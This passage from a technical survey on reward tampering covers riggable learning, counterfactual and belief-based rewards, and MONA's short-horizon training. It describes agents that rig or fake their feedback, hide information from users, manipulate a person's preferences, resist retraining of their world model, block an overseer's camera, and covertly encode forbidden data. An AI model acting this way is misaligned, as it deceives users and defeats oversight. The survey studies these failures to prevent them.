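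They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, which uses the reward function it would have learned if it had walked straight to the mother. They trained both with Q-learning, 1,000 times for each setup, and treated the mother's answer as correct. The table gives the values of the optimal policies.

| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent's plan | Its apparent value | Its true value | Counterfactual agent's value |
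|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, with either answer equally likely | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Every row uses the same learning rule. The rule is riggable in the first two rows, unriggable but influenceable in the third, and uninfluenceable in the last, so these properties depend on the agent's beliefs as well as on the rule.

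The counterfactual agent was bound to do well because the mother's answer counts as correct by definition, so the standard agent's mistakes are more informative. In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say, but the rule counts only answers the agent has heard, so it walks over to get one. In the second row, it avoids asking because it knows that either parent would say "doctor".

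A riggable process can even make an agent accept a loss under every reward function it is considering. In a one-step version of the first row, Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function is right. The agent still asks her, because a reward of 9 as a banker is higher than a reward of 1 as a doctor. They prove that an optimal agent never accepts such a loss if its learning process is unriggable.

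### Direct learning

One way to make the learning process uninfluenceable is to drop the implemented reward function, at least conceptually, and have the agent maximise the intended one, $\Theta^R_*$, which it doesn't know. User feedback then serves only as evidence about the intended function. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning and give cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, as an example.

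The agent starts with a prior $P(\theta^R_*)$ over intended reward functions and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the states and user data under each function. For each policy, the pseudo-code (Algorithm 4) simulates complete futures, including the data that the user would provide along the way. For one such future together with the agent's past, let $a$ be all the actions and $x$ all the states and user data. Bayes' rule gives

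$$P(\theta^R_* \mid x, a) \propto P(\theta^R_*)\, P(x \mid \theta^R_*, a),$$

and the agent scores the states by their expected reward under this distribution. The agent takes the first action of the policy with the highest average score.

Everitt and colleagues warn that a simpler design, which plans with a best guess at the reward function from the data so far, produces a TI-ignoring agent. In the rocks-or-diamonds example, the current guess values each object at half a point, so gathering 10 rocks is worth 5 and asking the user adds nothing. Algorithm 4 includes the learning in the simulation and calculates that asking first is worth 6.

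A direct learner also gains nothing from the tricks in the first table if its likelihood describes them correctly. If it inverted the user's answer, it would read "diamonds" as "rocks". If it rigged the answer, it would learn nothing and could expect only 5. More generally, its only possible instrumental goal for the user's data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function (Claim 4). This claim requires the earlier assumptions about the reward function to hold for the user's data as well.

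In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It would make a detour to reach the user, whereas the TI-ignoring agent was corrected only because the user stood in its way. The direct learner wouldn't revise its estimate based on information from a source it knew to be untrustworthy.

The likelihood is the weak point because the designer has to specify by hand how user data relate to $\Theta^R_*$. The agent never observes $\Theta^R_*$ or the rewards it implies, so it can't learn this relationship from experience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the likelihood from a model in which the user is approximately rational, meaning that the user is more likely to take an action the better it serves the intended task. That model does not cover data the agent has corrupted, so the agent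 could treat a tampered answer as genuine. A bad likelihood can also lead the agent to ignore a genuine correction because it judges the correction uninformative.

Claim 4 also allows for an agent that wants more information, and Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

### Counterfactual reward functions

In the other design, the agent maximises what the implemented reward function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, chosen to have little influence on the user. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write and put in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write that function itself. If it is instead told to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope had the agent never been switched on, it learns nothing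 about that function by writing one itself.

The pseudo-code (Algorithm 5) evaluates each policy $\pi$ in four steps:

1. Sample a future under $\pi$, including the states and the updates to the implemented reward function.
2. Use Bayes' rule to sample an intended reward function that could explain those updates.
3. From the initial state, sample the implemented reward functions $\tilde\Theta^R_i$ that would have followed under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$.
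4. Score the states from step 1 with the functions from step 3, so that $V^\pi = \sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i; \tilde\Theta^R_i)$.

Repeating the sampling and averaging the scores makes the estimate more reliable. Under the assumptions from the previous section, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its implemented reward function is to make that function more informative about its counterfactual version (Claim 5).

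In the gridworld, let $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ be the policy of walking to the user and staying there, and suppose the agent has already learned how the user makes updates. The agent predicts that if it had followed $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, its reward function would have come to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds without needing to visit the user again.

This design does not need the hand-written likelihood if the user updates the reward function by a stable process that works the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds, because the agent can then learn that process from experience. But the agent will still ignore some real corrections. Suppose it breaks something in a way nobody foresaw, and the user changes the reward function in response. The agent disregards that change because, under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, nothing would have broken and the user would not have made it.

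Both designs can require a lot of computation. Their advantage over TI-ignoring planning is that the agent prepares for several possible reward functions, which may make it more careful about side effects.

### Keeping a way to switch the learning off

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore do a lot of rigorous work in advance. Even a process as simple as "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent". Few designers would trust themselves to get all this right and never need to change it.

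Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans for what it will learn but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process, so it has no reason to prevent them. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the currently implemented reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring current-RF agent.

This seems the best of the options, because a mistake in the prior, the likelihood or the safe policy can still be corrected. But the user has to notice the mistake, and an agent that is indifferent to its learning process won't protect that process from accidents.

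### An assistant that hides things from the user

Besides interrogating people, an agent can get more information in other unwelcome ways. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study a human and an AI assistant who share a reward function that only the human knows, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Each may see only part of the world. The assistant interferes with the human's observations if it takes one action when another, with the same effects on the world and the immediate reward, would have given her strictly more information.

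In one example, a user picks one of two machines on a computing cluster. She cares a lot whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of CPU. When both are CPU machines, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. The assistant can make one of them look like a GPU machine, see which she picks, and use what it learns to schedule her later jobs. If she always just picks her favourite, this is the assistant's best response. It makes her choice more informative about her reward function, which is the kind of goal that Claim 4 does not rule out.

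Emmons and colleagues find two other reasons to interfere:

- The assistant may know something the user doesn't. If it can't tell her which versions of a program are compatible with her system, it can hide the incompatible ones from the list. Any single act of hiding removes information, but a user who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one.
- The user may make mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual says which is better and by how much, while a summary says only which is better. The user is more likely to choose wrongly when the values she compares are close. In the standard model of such errors, with its rationality parameter set to 1, she can expect about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

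They prove that free and unlimited communication in both directions removes the need to interfere when the user acts optimally. Real communication takes effort and sometimes fails, so they expect the problem to persist in practice.

They also simulated a choice among five products, each with one attribute that the user sees and another that only the assistant might see. The assistant could hide the user's information about up to four products. When the assistant had no private information, hiding anything lowered the payoff. The more private information it had, the more worthwhile hiding became, up to a point, because hiding also removed information the user had. When the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products and so make the choice for her.

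These assistants share the user's goals completely, so the interference is for her benefit. A designer who sees an assistant withhold information therefore can't conclude from that alone that its objective is wrong.

### When the user's wishes change

Everitt and colleagues assume a single, fixed intended task. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's reward function can change over time, and the AI system can influence the change.

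One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If the system's reward depends on what Bob wants at each moment, it gets −100 the first time it shows him conspiracy theories and +100 each time after that, so over three or more steps its best policy is to convert him. If the system instead always uses the reward function Bob started with, it doesn't show him any. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would try to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind.

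A direct learner has trouble here because no single $\Theta^R_*$ explains what Bob says both before and after his conversion. Someone has to decide whether his earlier or later views are right, and more data will not settle that.

Counterfactual reward functions look more promising, because they refer to what Bob would have wanted without the agent's influence. They closely resemble an objective that Carroll and colleagues call natural shifts reward, which scores each step by the reward functions the person would probably have had at that time if the system had done nothing:

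$$\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\theta$ is the person's state of mind and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing.

This objective can still go wrong. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it. Left alone, he would keep the ambition, so the objective favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though he would then judge each step to be a loss of 10. A counterfactual agent whose safe policy was to do nothing would presumably do the same. The objective also does not reward helping people reach better wishes than they would have formed alone, which is much of what a tutor or a therapy chatbot is for.

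Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this condition.

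## Rewarding histories and beliefs instead of the latest observation

Protecting the reward function does not protect its inputs. The fake-diamond gridworld contains one real diamond, so an honest agent earns at most 1 per step, while an agent that fills its four-tile view with fakes can earn up to 4. A current-RF agent would also fill its view with fakes, because its present reward function counts real and fake diamonds in a predicted observation equally.

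Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations a delusion box. They argue that an agent whose reward is part of its observations will use the box to give itself the maximum reward, 1, at every step once it is confident enough that the box exists. If the agent expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will start using the box at the latest when its estimated probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two-thirds for $\bar r = 0.5$.

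This agent can falsify its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it loses no information by deluding itself. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations has to replace them to fake success, and then it can no longer see its real surroundings. Sharing one sensor between the agent and the reward function therefore weakens the incentive to tamper, though perhaps not by much. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the way to the goal area can collect its fake reward without seeing anything real.

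A deluded agent may still do harm. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case where the environment can alter the agent's code, the optimal reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to preserve its code.

### Rewarding the whole record

One remedy is to compute the reward from everything the agent has done and observed:

$$R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t, A_t; \Theta^R_t).$$

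According to Claim 7 of the tampering paper, if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids the RF-input tampering problem. The history shows whether each action was the one this policy would have chosen, so the function can reward the agent until it first departs from the policy. In the fake-diamond grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, walks right to push the diamond into the goal area, and then stops. An agent that went to the fake-diamond tile would stop receiving reward, whatever its camera showed afterwards.

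A designer who knew such a policy could program the agent to follow it, so this function is of little practical use. A useful function would detect when the task is done and let the agent search for an efficient way to do it. For example, it could reward visible diamonds unless the history includes a visit to the fake-diamond tile, but that only covers forms of tampering that the designer has thought of. The assumption that a reliable policy exists can also fail, because no policy is likely to be reliable in a random or unknown environment unless the observations carry some information about the task.

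History-based rewards also don't prevent RF tampering. If an agent replaces its reward function, its later rewards come from the new function, so it escapes any penalty under the old one. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining history-based rewards with one of the designs that protect the reward function. A current-RF agent, for instance, would use its current function to score any plan to replace that function, and the current function gives no reward for departing from the policy.

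### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief.

His main example is a world with three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is true if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was true, but with probability 0.01 it flips. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but not $r$. It can also replace both observations with values of its choice, which gives it a delusion box. Its utility is 1 when its guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise.

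The agent first learns how this world works during a training period. Its observations normally repeat every seven steps, which two true-or-false variables can't produce because they have only four combinations. If the agent fakes its observations for a few steps, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway. The agent can infer that there is a third variable, and the utility function is defined in terms of that variable in the learned model.

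While the agent observes the world, it guesses right every time, because $r$ is the value of $s$ one step earlier. If it fakes its observations, it has to extrapolate from the last real ones, and at each step there is a 0.01 chance of a flip that it won't notice. The chance of no flip in $n$ steps is $0.99^n$, or about 37% after 100 steps. The agent would still guess right about 66% of the time at that point, because some flips cancel out or leave the current $r$ unchanged, but its accuracy drifts towards one half. (These percentages follow from the rules of the example; Hibbard does not calculate them.) Faking observations doesn't change $r$, so it only makes the agent's guesses worse.

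In Hibbard's other example, the agent must predict a variable that it observes directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. An agent that observes the variable is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so its average utility is 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an agent that can't observe it.

Hibbard gives only these two examples, not a general proof. He also notes that the designer has to specify the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The specification must later match something in that model, such as the unobserved variable or, in a realistic case, a particular person's health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep exploring. The agent also values observation only because its world is unpredictable. In a deterministic world, once it had an accurate model, it could predict everything without observing,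 so it would have no reason to avoid the delusion box. Its predictions would still be correct as long as the model stayed accurate.

The approach also depends on the model being accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair reply for gross errors, but a model could predict the world well and still represent the one thing that matters for the reward in a form that the utility function evaluates incorrectly.

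If utility depends on what people value, the agent might also gain by corrupting the people. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time. This resembles judging Bob's future by the wishes he started with, and it would presumably entrench bad wishes in the same way.

### Rewarding beliefs

Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's proposal to their framework as belief-based rewards. A planning agent can forecast its observations with a predictive model, which summarises the agent's past actions and observations in a belief state $B_t$. For any policy, the model makes the same forecast from $B_t$ as it would from the full record.

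The belief state might be a list of probabilities for the possible hidden states of the world, or the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. The reward is $R(B_t; \Theta^R)$, so observations affect it only by changing the agent's beliefs. An agent that has taped a fake diamond over its camera has a record of doing so, so it should not become more confident that a real diamond is in place.

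A reward based on beliefs depends on how the model encodes them. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour with the second. This is another source of time-inconsistency, and the designer again has to choose between TI-considering and TI-ignoring planning.

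A TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8). It might therefore resist further training, even if the training would make the model more accurate. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9), if it also plans as if its future selves won't use later versions of the model as information about the world. Both claims assume the reward function is fixed and the model is private in the same sense as before. Developers can retrain a TI-ignoring agent's model without resistance, but they must then make sure the reward function still interprets the new belief states correctly.

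Claim 9 is about the model, not the observations. The agent can still influence its beliefs by choosing what to observe, and whether it benefits from knowing the truth depends on the reward function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to a diamond being in place. If it tapes a picture over its camera, its belief stays at 0.3. If it looks, its belief goes to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.7, so its expected belief is still 0.3. The table shows the expected reward of each choice for this agent and for one that starts with a belief of 0.97.

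| Reward for a belief $b$ | Look, from 0.3 | Tape, from 0.3 | Look, from 0.97 | Tape, from 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if $b \geq 0.95$, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1 if $b \geq 0.25$, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| $b^2$ | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

If the reward requires a belief of at least 0.95, looking yields a reward of 0.3 on average and taping yields nothing. If it requires only 0.25, taping yields 1 and looking still yields 0.3 on average, so the agent prefers ignorance. The stricter threshold doesn't remove this problem completely, because an agent that is already 97% sure gains nothing by checking and has a 3% chance of losing its reward.

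Looking never lowers the expected reward if the reward is a convex function of the belief, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. The function $b^2$ is convex, but it also rewards certainty itself and might encourage too much checking. Hibbard's agent doesn't need a specially shaped reward, because with a belief $p$ that $r$ is true, it picks the likelier answer and expects $\max(p, 1-p)$, which is already convex. It benefits from accurate beliefs because it has to act on them.

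### Conditions for success

Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve the RF-input tampering problem only if the reward function can accurately determine from the belief state whether the task is complete. If it is wrong about some belief states, the agent can gain by entering them. Because a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to alter its model, the relationship between the world and the belief states should be stable. This makes the belief states interpretable in principle, but interpreting them could be difficult in practice if the belief state is the internal state of a large network.

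The observations must also sometimes reveal progress on the task, because a belief state summarises the agent's record and can't contain information that the record lacks. Training a model to predict observations doesn't reward it for keeping track of real diamonds unless they could affect something the agent might see later.

The gridworld meets this condition. The agent starts with a clear view, and trying to add a fifth fake removes the other four. Even when fakes cover the view, the real diamonds could become visible again, so tracking them is still useful to the model.

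If the fakes were permanent, nothing the agent saw after adding the fourth would depend on the real diamonds. A model trained only to predict observations could then represent only the fakes. The reward function might interpret this belief state as four diamonds in the goal area, and the agent would again gain by tampering. If the agent had an additional sensor that it couldn't cover, tracking the real diamonds would still help the model predict observations.

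Basing the reward on something inside the agent also doesn't help if the agent can set it directly. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, trained agents on a gridworld task with a key and a door, and added a reward for relieving four internal needs, including needs to see new views and pick up objects. In one condition, an otherwise useless action set all the needs to zero and gave the agent the full reward for relieving them. Metoyer classes this as input tampering because it changes the need state used to compute the reward. The average success rate over training was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4 out of 20.

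Late in training, the agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice. The damage may have come mostly from losing the extra reward as a guide to the task. Metoyer tested only one reward on one task and didn't penalize the agents for using the reset.

Metoyer's earlier paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), found that agents exploited a reset in two tasks even though solving the task was optimal under the reward. A modest penalty for using the reset led them back to solving the task. So agents may tamper even when the optimal policy has no incentive to, if tampering is easier to learn than the task.

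### The combined design

For protection against both kinds of tampering, Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring current-RF optimization. In the pseudo-code (Algorithm 7), the agent starts from its present belief state $b_t$, predictive model $\theta^{PM}_t$ and reward function $\theta^R_t$. It evaluates each policy $\pi$ by

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(B_i;\theta^R_t)\,\Big|\,b_t,\theta^{PM}_t,\pi\Big]$$

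and takes the first action of the best policy.

The agent gains nothing by changing its reward function or its model, because its current model generates all the predicted beliefs and its current reward function scores them. In the fake-diamond grid, the agent predicts that after collecting four fakes it would believe the goal area contains no real diamonds, which scores 0. After pushing the real diamond there, it would believe the area contains one, which scores 1.

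The diagram for this design still has a path from the agent's action through its observations and beliefs to its reward. The designer can't remove that path, because the agent has to learn about the world through its observations. The case for the design therefore depends partly on the diagram, which rules out incentives to change the model or the reward function, and partly on how well the reward function interprets beliefs.

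Replacing the belief state with the full history gives an almost identical algorithm (Algorithm 6). Everitt and colleagues leave it to experiments to show which kind of reward function is easier to train, and suggest that the best ones might use both histories and beliefs. They also note that an agent can be TI-considering about its model and TI-ignoring about its reward function. Such an agent would protect its model from accidents and still accept corrections to its reward function, but it might resist retraining of the model. Direct learning can also use belief-based rewards if the designer redefines the intended task in terms of the agent's beliefs.

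No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an agent rewarded through its own learned world model avoids input tampering. In the tomato-watering test of MCVL, the researchers supplied the model that tracked the real tomatoes instead of having the agent learn it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a related theoretical paper, defines a measure of care based on the state of the person cared for and considers two forms of input tampering: a falsified report and a hidden observation. It leaves open whether a large model forms the internal description of that person that the approach needs.

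### Shortening the planning horizon

Researchers have tested a different remedy, which is to stop the agent from planning far enough ahead to benefit from tampering. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which estimates how useful the action will be later. The agent's later rewards don't count towards the choice. Under the formal test, the agent has a control incentive on the present state, reward and approval when it chooses an action, but not on any later state or reward.

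One of their experiments uses a gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both.

Farquhar and colleagues took the approval from the value function of a policy that did not tamper. An agent optimised one step ahead delivered a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, at some horizons the agent did the task well without learning to block the camera.

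MONA requires an overseer with useful foresight instead of a reward function that can interpret the agent's beliefs. The agent will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that increases reward within a single step, and the agent can still gain by manipulating the person who gives the approval. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, when they judged the risks to be limited.

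The approval also must not depend on what happens after the action. In another experiment, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them from the rewritten text. When the researchers based the approval on a frozen model's decisions on the rewrites, the trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the released data from a neural-network version of the camera experiment. Ordinary training led to tampering in 91.5% of cases. With MONA, the agent never tampered and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with approval predicted by a trained classifier. The best run again showed no tampering, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps,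 compared with about a million in the original experiment. Agents that had barely learned the task may not have had time to learn the exploit either, so the result is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe.
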